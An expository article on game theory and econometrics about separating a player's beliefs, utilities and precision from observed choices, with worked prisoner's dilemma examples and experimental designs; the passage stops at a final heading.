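# Identifying a player's own payoffs and non-strategic preferences from choices in games

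## Games, beliefs and what it means to identify a payoff

Revealed preference analysis uses people's choices to infer what they want. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, noted that the term has a clear meaning when people know what each option will bring them. A player in a game does not know this, because her outcome also depends on another player's choice. She acts on what she wants and what she expects the other player to do, so an observer who sees only her action has to separate the two.

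A single action in the prisoner's dilemma can have many explanations. In *Epistemic Experiments* (Healy, 2024), subjects at Ohio State University played the version below. Two players each pick C (cooperate) or D (defect) without seeing the other's pick. Each cell lists the row player's payment in dollars, then the column player's.

| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays C** | 10, 10 | 1, 15 |
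| **Row plays D** | 15, 1 | 5, 5 |

If the row player chooses D, the observer can explain her choice in several ways. The most obvious explanation is money, since D pays her 15 rather than 10 if the other player cooperates and 5 rather than 1 if he defects. She may also care about the other player's payoff, and choose D to avoid finishing 14 dollars behind him. She may be glad to cooperate with a cooperator but expect the other player to defect. She may have ignored the other player and picked the row with the largest number in it. Or she may have meant to choose C and chosen D by mistake.

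Healy asked subjects to report how they valued the outcomes and what they expected the other player to do, and paid them in a way that rewarded honest answers. Of the 144 subjects in the main comparison, 99 chose D. For 79 of them, the reported values made D the better action whatever the other player did. For another seven, D was better only given what they expected the other player to do. The remaining 13 chose D although C was the better action given their reported values and expectations. An observer who took every D as a sign of selfish preferences would have been wrong about one defector in five. C was the better action for only 24 of the 45 subjects who chose it. Another 18 chose C after reporting values that made D better whatever the other player did.

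### Payoffs, utilities and beliefs

A normal-form game consists of a set of players, a finite set of actions for each, and a table that gives every player's payoff for every combination of actions. All players choose at the same time. A player's own payoff is the number the table assigns to her, which in experiments is usually money. Her utility is what she actually cares about, and it may also depend on the other player's payoff or action. Healy calls the table of dollar amounts, which the experimenter chooses, a "game form" and keeps the word "game" for the table of utilities, which the experimenter cannot observe.

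A belief is the set of probabilities a player assigns to the other player's actions. Write *p* for the probability that the row player gives to the other player choosing C, and *u*(C,D) for her utility when she plays C and he plays D. Her expected utility from each action is then

U(C) = p · u(C,C) + (1 − p) · u(C,D)

U(D) = p · u(D,C) + (1 − p) · u(D,D)

and her best response is the action with the higher expected utility. If her utility is simply her own payoff in dollars, U(C) = 1 + 9p and U(D) = 5 + 10p. D is better for every possible *p*, and economists call such an action dominant.

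If a player loses half a unit of utility for every dollar of difference between the two payments, her utilities are 10 for (C,C), −6 for (C,D), 8 for (D,C) and 5 for (D,D), so U(C) = 16p − 6 and U(D) = 5 + 3p. She prefers C only if *p* exceeds 11/13, or about 0.85. At *p* = 0.8 she would rather cooperate if the other player does, and she thinks he very probably will, but she still chooses D, as the selfish player does.

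### Noise and levels of reasoning

People do not always choose their best response, and they seem to miss it more often when missing it costs little. The usual way to model this is the logit quantal best response. As Wright and Leyton-Brown (2020), in *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior*, define it, a player chooses action *a* with probability

P(a) = exp[λ · U(a)] / Σ exp[λ · U(b)]

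where the sum runs over all her actions *b*. The parameter λ, called the precision, governs how sharply her choices respond to differences in expected utility. At λ = 0 she picks every action equally often, and as λ grows without limit she approaches an exact best response. A quantal response equilibrium (QRE), a concept that McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995, is a state in which every player responds in this noisy way to the others' true choice probabilities.

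Other models drop the assumption that players predict each other correctly. In a level-k model each player has a level, which counts the steps of reasoning she performs. Level-0 players follow some simple rule, level-1 players best respond to level-0 play, level-2 players best respond to level-1 play, and so on. Cognitive hierarchy models change one thing: a player at a given level responds to a mixture of all the levels below her. Quantal cognitive hierarchy adds logit noise to this. Chui, Hartline and Wright (2023), in *Non-Strategic Econometrics (for Initial Play)*, write it as a recursion. Let L(k) be the share of players at level *k* and π(k) the choice probabilities at that level, with the π inside each response belonging to the other player. For the lowest three levels the recursion gives

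Level 0: π(0) = f(G), a fixed function *f* of the game's payoffs

Level 1: π(1) = quantal best response to π(0)

Level 2: π(2) = quantal best response to [L(0) · π(0) + L(1) · π(1)] / [L(0) + L(1)]

A level-2 player therefore believes that everyone else is at level 0 or level 1, and she is right about their relative proportions. The model's prediction for the population is the average of the π(k), weighted by the shares L(k). Researchers commonly assume that these shares follow a Poisson distribution, so that a single parameter, the mean level, determines them all.

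The recursion starts from the level-0 rule, *f*. *ElementaryNet* (2025) points out that this rule determines behaviour at every level, since the higher levels respond to it directly or indirectly. The early models assumed that level-0 players choose uniformly at random. This assumption matters because, according to *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* (2016), the level distributions that best fit experimental data tend to put a large proportion of players at level 0.

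Level-0 players are the standard example of non-strategic behaviour. In the usage that Wright and Leyton-Brown find most common, a strategic player forms probabilistic beliefs about what the others will do and acts on them, while a non-strategic player follows some rule without predicting anyone's behaviour. Some authors instead call an agent strategic if it considers the effects of its own actions at all, a distinction that makes sense even when there is nobody else in the game. *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?* counts a player as strategic if she has any theory of how to play, whether or not she best responds to a belief. A weakness of the common usage is that a rule that doesn't mention beliefs may produce the same choices as one that depends on them, which led Wright and Leyton-Brown to propose a formal definition.

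"Nonstrategic" also has an unrelated technical meaning. In the literature on the structure of games, the nonstrategic component of a player's payoff is the part that depends only on the other player's action. For example, if the row player gets an extra 3 dollars whenever the column player picks C, the extra money gives her no reason to change her own choice.

### Three ways to fall short of identification

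In Healy's experiment, 30.4 per cent of subjects cooperated, and at least three quite different models reproduce that figure. The first is a QRE in which everyone cares only about her own dollars and the precision is about 0.19. The second is a noiseless population in which 30.4 per cent have a dominant preference for C and the rest are selfish. The third is a level-k model with selfish, exact best responders, in which about 61 per cent of players are at level 0 and toss a coin, while all higher levels defect. If an observer could see only the frequency of C in this one game, the three models would be observationally equivalent, meaning that they give the same probabilities to everything the observer could see.

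Identification is the absence of this problem. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel 2018), a survey of more than two dozen uses of the word in econometrics, starts from what an observer could learn from unlimited data of the kind at hand. A parameter is identified if no two different values of it are observationally equivalent. Because the data are assumed to be unlimited, the question of identification comes before any statistics. The answer also depends on the model, because the observer's assumptions determine which alternatives remain possible.

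Some parameters stay open however much data the observer collects. The logit formula implies that

log [P(D) / P(C)] = λ · [U(D) − U(C)]

so the choice frequencies fix the product on the right and leave its two factors undetermined. Doubling every utility and halving λ changes nothing that anyone could observe. The definition in Dufour and Hsiao (2006) helps to say what survives: a function of the parameters is identifiable if it takes the same value in all observationally equivalent cases. The product passes that test. Precision and the scale of utility do not pass it separately, and researchers have to fix one of them by convention.

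Elsewhere the data only confine a parameter to a range, and econometricians then call it set identified. Manski gives an example, although he uses it to make a broader point about beliefs. In the ultimatum game a proposer offers a division of a sum of money, and the responder either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Each of Manski's six types of proposer has one of two utilities (own payoff alone, or the product of the two payoffs, which is a strong form of fairness) and one of three beliefs about which offers the responder will accept. Four of the types, including at least one with each utility, offer exactly half. Of the other two, a selfish type offers a quarter and a fair-minded type offers two thirds. If 70 per cent of proposers offer half, 20 per cent a quarter and 10 per cent two thirds, the fair-minded share is between 10 and 80 per cent, and more offers in the same proportions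 would not narrow that range. *Inferring decision processes from economic experiments* reaches a similar result for simple games of proposal and response: without the assumption that subjects have correct expectations, a suitable experiment puts informative bounds on the distribution of types but does not, in general, determine it exactly.

A parameter can be identified and still be impractical to estimate. If λ is close to zero, choices hardly respond to utilities, and only an enormous sample would reveal the slight response. Lewbel describes a related condition, weak identification, in which a parameter is so close to being unidentified that the usual formulas misjudge the precision of its estimate. In real data this is purely a problem of sample size and goes away as the sample grows. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, simulated a single decision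 maker, outside any game, whose beliefs and utilities both had to be inferred from choices. Choices under uncertainty alone could barely separate the two, because an error in one can offset an error in the other when expected utility is calculated. Replacing some of these choices with lotteries whose probabilities were given made the utilities identifiable in principle, because beliefs no longer affected those choices. But for the same total number of choices, it narrowed the range of uncertainty around the utilities by less than 1 per cent.

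### What the observer may have to work with

A single choice rules out very little. If the player always best responds, it can rule out some combinations of utility and belief, but under the logit formula it strictly rules out none, because every action has positive probability. Choice frequencies in one game are more informative, but in a two-by-two game they give only one number per player, and the equation for that number contains the belief, the precision and four utilities.

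Frequencies from several games supply more equations, provided that something stays the same across games. *An empirical model of non-equilibrium behavior in games* (Kline, 2018) gives sufficient conditions under which such a model is point identified, even when reasoning differs between people and within the same person over time. Aguirregabiria and Xie (2016), in *Identification of Biased Beliefs in Games of Incomplete Information Using Experimental Data*, keep one player's payments fixed while varying the other's.

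Manski concluded that choice data alone cannot support the study of decisions under partial information, and argued for asking people what they expect. Healy measures a subject's belief that the other player will choose C by finding the probability *q* at which she is indifferent between a prize that depends on that choice and a lottery that pays the same prize with probability *q*. Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2006), in *Actions and Beliefs*, combined answers to probability questions with choices in an ultimatum game to estimate preferences over how money is divided. Asking about beliefs may, however, disturb the behaviour under study. Rutström and Wilcox (2008), in *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs*, found that it could change play in a repeated matching game, though only among players in the role with very unequal possible payoffs. Healy ran the same games with and without the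 questions and saw a difference in one of eight. Asking can therefore change play, but the effect seems to depend on the game, and a researcher can test for it.

Stated utilities are rarer. Healy obtained them by asking subjects to compare an outcome, such as both players getting 10 dollars, with a gamble between a very good outcome and a very bad one. Each subject reported the chance of the very good outcome that would make the two equally attractive. These reports cover outcomes only. To elicit how much a subject values the act of cooperating, an experimenter would sometimes have to make her cooperate, and an opponent who knew this would change his expectations. The 18 subjects who cooperated against their own reported interests may therefore have made a mistake, or they may have valued cooperating for its own sake, which the reports could not show.

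What researchers need to infer also depends on whether the data come from an experiment or the field. In an experiment, the researcher sets the money payments and so knows them exactly. Aguirregabiria and Xie describe two shortcuts used in most experimental work. One treats utility as equal to money and infers beliefs from choices, and the other treats beliefs as correct and infers the utility of money. Either assumption can fail, because people may dislike risk, feel losses more than gains or care about the other player, and their predictions may be wrong. In field data, such as auction bids, even the payoffs are unknown, because no record shows what the object was worth to each bidder. Researchers using field data commonly assume equilibrium, which lets them use the other players' actual behaviour as each player's belief and then solve for her utility. Chui and colleagues separate the "valuation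 parameters" that researchers want to estimate in such studies from "behavioural parameters" such as the precision and the mean level of reasoning. An analyst who only wants to know what the object is worth still has to estimate or assume the behavioural parameters to infer a valuation from the bids.

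## What the choices in a single game leave undetermined

Suppose an observer watches one player choose in the same game often enough to know the exact frequency of each of her actions. Suppose also that she makes logit quantal best responses and that her belief and utility stay fixed. These assumptions make the observer's task easier than it would be with real players, who learn and change their minds, but they still leave most of the player's utility undetermined.

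Let the player have *n* actions and the other player *m*. Write *u*(i,j) for her utility when she picks action *i* and he picks action *j*, and *b*(j) for the probability she gives to *j*. Her expected utility from action *i* is

U(i) = Σ b(j) · u(i,j)

where the sum runs over the other player's actions. Under the logit formula, the probabilities of two actions *i* and *k* have the same denominator. Dividing one by the other removes it, and taking logarithms gives

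log [P(i) / P(k)] = λ · Σ b(j) · [u(i,j) − u(k,j)]

The left side is the log-odds between the two actions, which the observer can calculate from the frequencies. The right side is the precision times a sum of utility differences, each weighted by a belief. Each difference is only between cells in the same column of the table, meaning two of her actions against the same action of his.

The frequencies of *n* actions add up to one, so they supply *n* − 1 independent numbers. The unknowns are the *nm* utilities, the *m* − 1 free probabilities in the belief, and the precision, for a total of *nm* + *m*. The shortfall grows with the size of the game, since a two-by-two game supplies one number for six unknowns and a three-by-three game supplies two for twelve.

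Knowing a player's utilities helps an observer of a single game more than knowing the player's beliefs. An observer who knows the utilities and the precision has only the *m* − 1 probabilities left to find, and the *n* − 1 equations are usually enough when the game has equally many rows and columns. An observer who knows the belief and the precision must still find *nm* utilities from the same *n* − 1 equations. Aguirregabiria and Xie describe two shortcuts, treating utility as money and treating beliefs as correct. The first can therefore work within a single game, but the second cannot reveal the utilities there without some further restriction on them.

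### Three changes that leave behaviour untouched

The simplest undetectable change adds an opponent-only payoff term. Take any function *c*(j) of the other player's action and add it to the player's utility in every cell of column *j*. Each difference in the log-odds formula becomes

[u(i,j) + c(j)] − [u(k,j) + c(j)] = u(i,j) − u(k,j)

and the added term disappears. This happens column by column, before the belief or the precision comes in, so the change is undetectable whatever she expects and however noisily she chooses. It would be just as undetectable if she always chose her exact best response.

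The term has to be added to her utility, which is not quite the same as adding it to her payment. Suppose her utility is the square root of her dollars. In Healy's prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a cooperator then gains her √15 − √10, or about 0.71. If she receives 3 extra dollars whenever he cooperates, the gain falls to √18 − √13, or about 0.64. The extra money leaves her choices unchanged only if her utility is linear in money. It could also change her expectations, if she thinks the other player might cooperate in order to give her the 3 dollars.

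Multiplying utility by a constant and dividing the precision λ by the same constant, as in the previous section, also leaves the log-odds unchanged. An estimate of λ therefore means nothing without its units. The precision of about 0.19 that fits Healy's cooperation rate applies to payments in dollars, and the same behaviour gives 0.0019 if the analyst enters them in cents. Choice frequencies alone also cannot distinguish a careful player with little at stake from a careless one with a lot at stake, which makes it hard to estimate λ together with an unknown value.

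The remaining change works inside the sum. The belief and the utility difference for a column appear only as a product, so stretching one and shrinking the other in proportion has no effect. Take any other belief *b′* that gives every column a positive probability, and replace the utilities by

u′(i,j) = u(i,j) · b(j) / b′(j)

Then *b′*(j) · *u′*(i,j) equals *b*(j) · *u*(i,j) in every cell, so all expected utilities and choice probabilities stay the same. An observer who places no restrictions on utility therefore cannot rule out any belief of this kind. But because the stretching factor is positive, whichever action was better in a column remains better.

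These three changes are only part of the problem. Setting λ to 1 and fixing an arbitrary zero in each column removes the first two, but leaves (*n* − 1)*m* utility differences and *m* − 1 probabilities unknown. In a two-by-two game, there are three unknowns and only one observed number, so two equations are missing. Stretching and shrinking columns accounts for one of them. The other is missing because the observer sees only the sum over columns, so a gain in one column can offset a loss in another.

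A small example shows both. A player and her opponent each choose between actions 0 and 1. She picks action 1 with probability 0.731, so her log-odds of choosing action 1 over action 0 are 1. With λ set to 1, each row of the following table is consistent with this probability. The differences are her utility from action 1 minus her utility from action 0.

| Difference if he plays 0 | Difference if he plays 1 | Her belief that he plays 1 | Log-odds |
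|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 · (−1) + 0.5 · 3 = 1 |
| −2 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 · (−2) + 0.75 · 2 = 1 |
| 1 | 1 | any | 1 |

In the first two rows she wants to match the other player's action. Stretching the first column and shrinking the second turns the first row into the second row. In the first column the difference doubles while the belief falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and in the second the difference shrinks by a third while the belief rises by half. In the last row she prefers action 1 whatever he does, so her belief doesn't matter. Stretching or shrinking the columns can't produce that row, because the sign in the first column has changed. The row fits only because a loss of 1 and a gain of 3, equally weighted, have the same expected value as a certain gain of 1.

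The three rows imply different choices once her belief changes. If she became certain that the other player would pick 0, she would pick action 1 with probability 0.27 in the first row, 0.12 in the second and 0.73 in the third. An analyst who used one of the three to predict her choices under a new belief could therefore be badly wrong, even though it fits the existing data perfectly.

### Opponent-only payoff terms and welfare

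Terms that depend only on the opponent's action don't affect predictions of the player's choices at a given belief, but they matter a great deal for learning which outcomes she prefers. For example, in a prisoner's dilemma where the player's utilities equal her own payoffs, she might get 3 for mutual cooperation, 0 if she cooperates and he defects, 5 if she defects and he cooperates, and 1 for mutual defection. A second version of the game subtracts 3 from both of her payoffs in the column where he cooperates.

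| Her utility | Original: he plays C | Original: he plays D | Altered: he plays C | Altered: he plays D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **She plays C** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **She plays D** | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

If she believes that he will cooperate with probability *p*, defecting is better for her than cooperating by 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, in both versions. So for any given belief, her choices are the same in both. At *p* = 0.5 and λ = 1, for example, she defects with probability 0.82 in either game. But she prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection in the original game, where her payoffs are 3 and 1, and has the opposite preference in the altered game, where they are 0 and 1.

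If the other player's utilities change in the same way, the game stops being a dilemma. Both players still defect for the same reasons, but mutual defection is now better for both than mutual cooperation. Subtracting 5 instead of 3 makes mutual defection the best of the four outcomes for each player. A planner who saw only their choices could not tell whether a law forcing everyone to cooperate would help or hurt the players.

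The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes preference as a relation between options, and in a simultaneous game the player's options are her own actions. She cannot choose between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, because the opponent would also have to change his action to move from one to the other.

Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010), in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, built a general theory on this fact. They draw a finite game as a graph in which each node is a combination of actions, and a line joins two nodes if only one player's action differs between them. Each line is labelled with the amount that player gains by switching. Two games with the same gains on every line are "strategically equivalent", and they have the same equilibria because the usual equilibrium concepts depend only on those gains. In one example, they take the battle of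 the sexes, in which two players want to coordinate but disagree about where, and add 1 to the row player's payoff whenever the column player picks a particular venue. The game keeps the same two equilibria in pure strategies, but the row player is 1 better off in one of them.

To choose one representative from each family of equivalent games, we can subtract from every entry the average of the player's payoffs in that column, so that the remaining payoffs in each column add up to zero. The subtracted averages form the nonstrategic component. The remainder splits in exactly one way into a potential component and a harmonic component. In the potential component, a single function of everybody's actions gives every player's gains from switching, as if the players shared one objective. The harmonic component contains the conflict, in the form of cycles in which some player always gains by switching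 actions. Matching pennies, where one player wants the two coins to match and the other wants them to differ, is purely harmonic.

Their formulas subtract the player's average payoff in each column, which in the prisoner's dilemma above is 4 where the other player cooperates and 0.5 where the other defects. This leaves −1 for cooperating and 1 for defecting in the first column, and −0.5 and 0.5 in the second. The altered game leaves the same remainder. If the game is symmetric, its harmonic component is zero, so the whole remainder is potential. The shared function is then 0 at mutual cooperation, 2 when one player defects and 3 when both do. In the part of the game that governs behaviour, the players therefore have a common interest in reaching mutual defection. Everything that makes this outcome regrettable is in the nonstrategic component, which doesn't affect either player's choices.

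The nonstrategic component can be a large part of a game. When two players have *h* actions each, the potential component has *h*² − 1 dimensions, the harmonic component has (*h* − 1)² and the nonstrategic component has 2*h*. In a two-by-two game these are 3, 1 and 4, so half of the payoff table's eight dimensions don't affect any comparison the players make. With three actions each, the share is a third. Candogan and colleagues also show that changing only this component can make a game's equilibria coincide with its efficient outcomes, those at which no player can gain without another losing.

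Setting the column averages to zero is a convention, and the theory would work with any other constant. Normalised utilities therefore don't show that the player is on average indifferent to what the other player does. The averages also depend on how the analyst lists the actions. If the table had a second row identical to "defect", the average in the first column would rise from 4 to about 4.33, although nobody's tastes had changed. *Decomposition of games* (2019) addresses a wider problem, that transforming a game and then decomposing it can give a different result from doing so in the opposite order. It defines classes of decompositions to restore commutativity.

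### Preferences over outcomes and preferences over one's own actions

Candogan and colleagues start from known utilities. Root and Sadler (2026), in *A Theory of Network Games Part I*, start from preferences and ask what an analyst assumes by writing down a particular utility function. Their subject is network games, in which each player responds to the actions of several others, such as friends or competing firms. Applied work usually lets a player's utility be a sum with one term for each opponent,

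u(s) = Σ g(j; own action, action of opponent j)

so that what one opponent does has no bearing on how another one affects her.

Whether this description is fair depends on which preferences it has to describe. Root and Sadler call a player's preferences separable if a sum of this kind reproduces her ranking of all outcomes, including those that differ only in what her opponents do. They call the preferences strategically separable if the sum reproduces only her ranking of her own actions, given each combination of her opponents' actions. A term that depends only on her opponents' actions can change her ranking of all outcomes but not her ranking of her own actions given what her opponents do.

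Two axioms express the difference. Opponent independence restricts her preferences over things she does not control, requiring that her ranking of the other opponents' actions not depend on what opponent *j* does. Strategic independence restricts her own decision. If *j*'s switch from one action to another can tip her from action A to action B, then the same switch must never tip her from B to A, whatever the remaining opponents do. For separable preferences, Root and Sadler need a joint axiom somewhat stronger than these two together, along with mild technical conditions. For strategically separable preferences, strategic independence is enough, but the technical conditions are more demanding because preferences over one's own actions provide far fewer comparisons that could reveal a violation. In particular, the opponents must have a rich set of actions. In finite games, where these conditions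 fail, the exact test may involve arbitrarily long sequences of comparisons.

One pair of utility functions in their paper takes the problem with welfare beyond opponent-only terms. Let *s* be the player's own action, *b* a constant and *G* a weighted sum of her opponents' actions. The functions are

u = b·s − s² + s · log G

ũ = −exp(s) − exp(b − s) · G

Under both functions, she prefers a higher action *s′* to a lower action *s* exactly when *G* exceeds exp(s + s′ − b). With *b* = 1 and a choice between the actions 0 and 1, she picks 1 under either function if *G* is above 1. But if she plays 1 and *G* rises from 0.5 to 2, her payoff rises from −0.69 to 0.69 under the first function and falls from −3.2 to −4.7 under the second. Her choices therefore don't reveal whether she likes or resents her opponents doing more. Root and Sadler conclude that the simpler function is good enough for finding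 equilibria and working out how they shift, but that "welfare analysis requires more caution".

This equivalence holds only when she knows what her opponents are doing, so it is weaker than the one for terms that depend only on her opponents' actions, which none of her choices could reveal. Suppose she thinks *G* is equally likely to be 2 or 0.4. Under the first function she compares the average of log *G* with zero, gets about −0.11, and picks 0. Under the second she compares the average of *G* with 1, gets 1.2, and picks 1. Her choices under uncertainty could therefore tell these two functions apart.

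### The other player's action as a state of the world

Decision theorists knew long before anyone tried to estimate games that different combinations of beliefs and utilities can explain the same choices. In their standard set-up, a person chooses among acts without knowing which state of the world will occur, and each act leads to some consequence in each state. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem gives conditions on her choices under which she acts as if she had a unique probability for every state and a utility for every consequence. The probabilities are unique only if we assume that a consequence has the same utility in every state. If utility may vary with the state, any other probabilities that give each possible state some weight can explain the same choices once the utilities are rescaled.

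A farmer who pays a high price for a bet that returns 100 dollars if the harvest fails may think failure likely, or she may think it unlikely but expect to need the money badly if it happens. Jacques Drèze and Edi Karni, two economists who worked on state-dependent utility, looked for further evidence to separate these explanations. Drèze considered people who can influence which state occurs, since the effort someone puts into bringing about a state is a sign of its worth to her. Karni, with David Schmeidler and Karl Vind, added as evidence the preferences a person would have if the probabilities of the states were specified.

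A normal-form game has this structure, with the other player's action as the state. If her utility varies with his action, whether out of reciprocity, envy or embarrassment, it is state-dependent. Drèze's approach does not work here, because the players choose simultaneously and she cannot influence his action. Games also give the analyst a particular reason to doubt that a consequence is worth the same in every state, because the state is another person's choice. She may feel differently about receiving 10 dollars after he has cooperated than after he has tried to exploit her.

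If the player's utility is assumed to depend only on her own money, the way she trades money in one column against money in another reveals her belief. A dollar is then worth the same to her in every column as long as she ends up with the same total, so the analyst can no longer rescale the utilities in one column relative to those in another.

Healy's way of asking for beliefs depends on the same assumption, because it sets a bet on the other player's cooperation against a lottery that pays the same prize with probability *q*. Let *w*(C) be what the prize is worth to a subject if he cooperates, *w*(D) what it is worth if he defects, and *p* her true belief that he will cooperate. The bet on his cooperation is worth p · w(C) to her. The lottery pays out with probability *q* whatever he does, so it is worth q · [p · w(C) + (1 − p) · w(D)]. The two are equal when

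q = p · w(C) / [p · w(C) + (1 − p) · w(D)]

which is her belief only if the prize is worth the same in both cases. If she values it twice as much after cooperation, a true belief of 0.5 appears as 0.67. For a modest cash prize the distortion may well be small, but the reported beliefs alone cannot confirm that.

### What richer choice data would add

Suppose the observer could see how the player ranks her actions at every belief she might hold, not just at the one she does hold. Gilboa and Schmeidler (2001; journal version 2003) start from such rankings in *A Derivation of Expected Utility Maximization in the Context of a Game*. They give conditions under which the same table of utilities, combined with each belief in turn, reproduces all the rankings and is almost unique. Because the table comes from preferences within the game, it includes whatever the player feels about reaching an outcome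 in that way, and the analyst does not have to import a utility for money from another setting.

In the two-by-two example, the observer would look for the belief at which the player's preference switches. If the differences are −1 and 3, she is indifferent when she gives the opponent's action 1 a probability of 0.25. If they are −2 and 2, she is indifferent at 0.5. If they are 1 and 1, she always prefers action 1. Her rankings at all beliefs thus distinguish three cases that a single frequency could not. The belief at which she switches determines the ratio of the two differences, but their scale remains undetermined.

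Gilboa and Schmeidler's main condition, the diversity axiom, is strong. It requires that for every strict ordering of up to four actions, there is some belief at which the player ranks them in that order. The prisoner's dilemma violates it because the player prefers D to C at every belief. Perea (2025), in *Expected utility as an expression of linear preference intensity*, objects that the axiom excludes many natural cases, even among those without weakly dominated actions. (An action is weakly dominated if another is at least as good at every belief and better at some.) Perea replaces it with two axioms under which the strength of preference between two actions varies linearly with the belief. When there are no weakly dominated actions, the resulting set of axioms holds in exactly the cases that an expected utility can represent.

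Dominance limits what this kind of evidence can show about a player's payoffs. Perea (2025), in *Consequentialism in dynamic games*, uses the result that when no action is weakly dominated, the utility differences are unique up to a common positive factor. This result does not apply to a prisoner's dilemma, because defecting dominates cooperating. If defecting is better for a player by 2 when the other player cooperates and by 1 when he defects, she ranks defecting above cooperating whatever she believes he will do. She would rank them the same way if the differences were 1 and 50, so her rankings alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

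Noisy choices can reveal more. Under the logit formula with λ = 1, a player with differences of 2 and 1 defects with probability 0.88 when she is sure that he will cooperate and 0.73 when she is sure that he will defect. Frequencies at two different known beliefs are enough to recover both differences, apart from their scale. This works only because the logit formula specifies how the frequency of a mistake depends on the payoff it loses. If that assumption is wrong, the recovered differences are wrong too.

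Such data are hard to collect because a player holds only one belief at a time, and her ranking at any other belief is hypothetical. To vary her belief, an experimenter could tell her how often earlier participants chose each action and pair her with one of them at random, or let a computer choose with stated probabilities. Using a computer makes the probabilities certain, but it removes the other person and may also remove the feelings that made her utility worth measuring. Another approach is to change the other player's payoffs and let her belief change in response.

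Even a complete set of rankings at every belief would leave the opponent-only terms open. Perea's example is an argument with a friend called Barbara. You can stay, leave and slam the door, or leave quietly, and if you stay Barbara will either shout or not. One utility table that fits your preferences is

| | Barbara would shout | Barbara would not shout |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay** | 2 | 0 |
| **Leave, slam the door** | 3 | 2 |
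| **Leave quietly** | 5 | 4 |

Read literally, the table describes you as caring, after you leave, about what Barbara would have done if you had stayed. Adding 1 to each entry in the second column removes that concern, because leaving quietly is then worth 5 in both columns and slamming the door is worth 3. Your ranking of the three options at each belief stays the same. On this evidence, whether you care about what Barbara would have done depends partly on which table the analyst writes down.

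To settle such questions, an observer needs comparisons between outcomes in different columns, which have to come from outside the game. Healy's stated utilities provide them by putting mutual cooperation and mutual defection on one scale. The drawback is that a subject values each outcome as a prize somebody offers her, whereas in the game she and the other player would bring it about themselves.

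## Separating beliefs from payoffs by changing the other player's situation

Data from several games can separate a player's belief from her utility if one changes between games while the other stays the same. Aguirregabiria and Xie keep the row player's payments the same in every game and change only the column player's. When one of his actions pays more, he will probably choose it more often, and a row player who sees his payments can work this out. If her choices then change, the reason must be a change in what she expects him to do, since her own payments are the same.

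The researcher writes several versions of a game, called treatments, and randomly assigns subjects to a version and a role. Subjects do not know whom they are playing. The design relies on an exclusion restriction, the assumption that the column player's payments affect the row player's belief but not her utility. Her choices must also differ between at least two treatments, which the researcher can check in the data. If they never differ, her belief may not have changed, or she may be ignoring the column player. Experiments with "ring games" use such changes in choices to count a player's steps of reasoning.

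### From choices to changes in belief

Suppose each player chooses between actions 0 and 1. Let B be the row player's belief that the column player will choose 1, and S her log-odds of choosing 1 over 0. With the precision set to 1, the log-odds formula from the previous section becomes a straight line,

S = α + βB

where α is her gain from playing 1 instead of 0 when he plays 0, and β is how much larger that gain is when he plays 1. If β were zero, his action would have no bearing on hers and her choices could not reveal her belief.

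Aguirregabiria and Xie allow subjects to differ in their private tastes for either action and in their beliefs, provided that neither these tastes nor the deviations from the average belief are related to the treatment. B is then the average belief in a treatment. The researcher can convert a choice frequency into S using any known distribution of private tastes, not only the one that gives the logit formula.

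If the researcher does not know that distribution, they can offer each subject a random private bonus for choosing action 1, paid whatever the other player does. The bonus at which half the subjects choose 1 offsets α + βB, so S is minus that bonus. *Nonparametric Identification of Incomplete Information Discrete Games with Non-equilibrium Behaviors* also does not assume that the distribution is known or that players are in equilibrium.

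Number the treatments 1, 2, 3 and so on. Because the row player's payments never change, α and β are the same in all of them. Subtracting the equation for treatment 1 from the equation for treatment *t* removes α:

S(t) − S(1) = β · [B(t) − B(1)]

Dividing by the same expression for treatment 2 removes β as well:

[S(t) − S(1)] / [S(2) − S(1)] = [B(t) − B(1)] / [B(2) − B(1)]

The left side comes from observed choices and the right side contains only beliefs. The researcher can therefore learn how far the player's belief moved between treatments 1 and *t*, relative to how far it moved between 1 and 2, without knowing anything about the player's utility.

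Her beliefs and utilities are still not fully identified. Call the ratio R(t), and let D stand for the unknown change in belief B(2) − B(1). Then

B(t) = B(1) + D · R(t)

β = [S(2) − S(1)] / D

α = S(1) − β · B(1)

Everything is known except the two constants B(1) and D. Adding treatments does not help, because each one brings one equation and one new belief.

### An example with three treatments

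Suppose the row player's log-odds are 0, 1 and 2 in three treatments. The table gives two sets of beliefs that fit these choices exactly, along with how often the column player actually chose 1.

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 | Treatment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Probability that she plays 1** | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| **Log-odds S** | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Her beliefs if α = −1 and β = 4** | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
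| **Her beliefs if α = −2 and β = 8** | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| **How often he plays 1** | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

In both sets, her belief changes twice as much from treatment 1 to treatment 3 as from treatment 1 to treatment 2. The choices do not show whether it rose or fell, since α = 3 and β = −4 fit equally well with beliefs of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. They do imply that β is at least 2 in absolute value, because her belief changes by the same amount twice and must stay between 0 and 1, so each change can be at most 0.5.

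The choices also allow a test of whether her beliefs are correct. If they were, his actual frequencies would give the same ratio as her log-odds. But his frequencies give (0.6 − 0.2) / (0.5 − 0.2), or about 1.33, and her log-odds give 2. No values of α and β can make these ratios equal, so her beliefs must be wrong in at least one treatment. With real data, the researcher also has to check whether sampling error could explain the difference.

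Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. Suppose his frequencies had been 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, which give the required ratio of 2. Her beliefs might be correct, or they might always lie halfway between the truth and 0.5, at 0.35, 0.45 and 0.55. Those beliefs also give a ratio of 2, as does any straight-line function of the truth. If her beliefs did lie halfway, β would be 10, but a researcher who assumed they were correct would estimate it at 5.

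### What closes the gap

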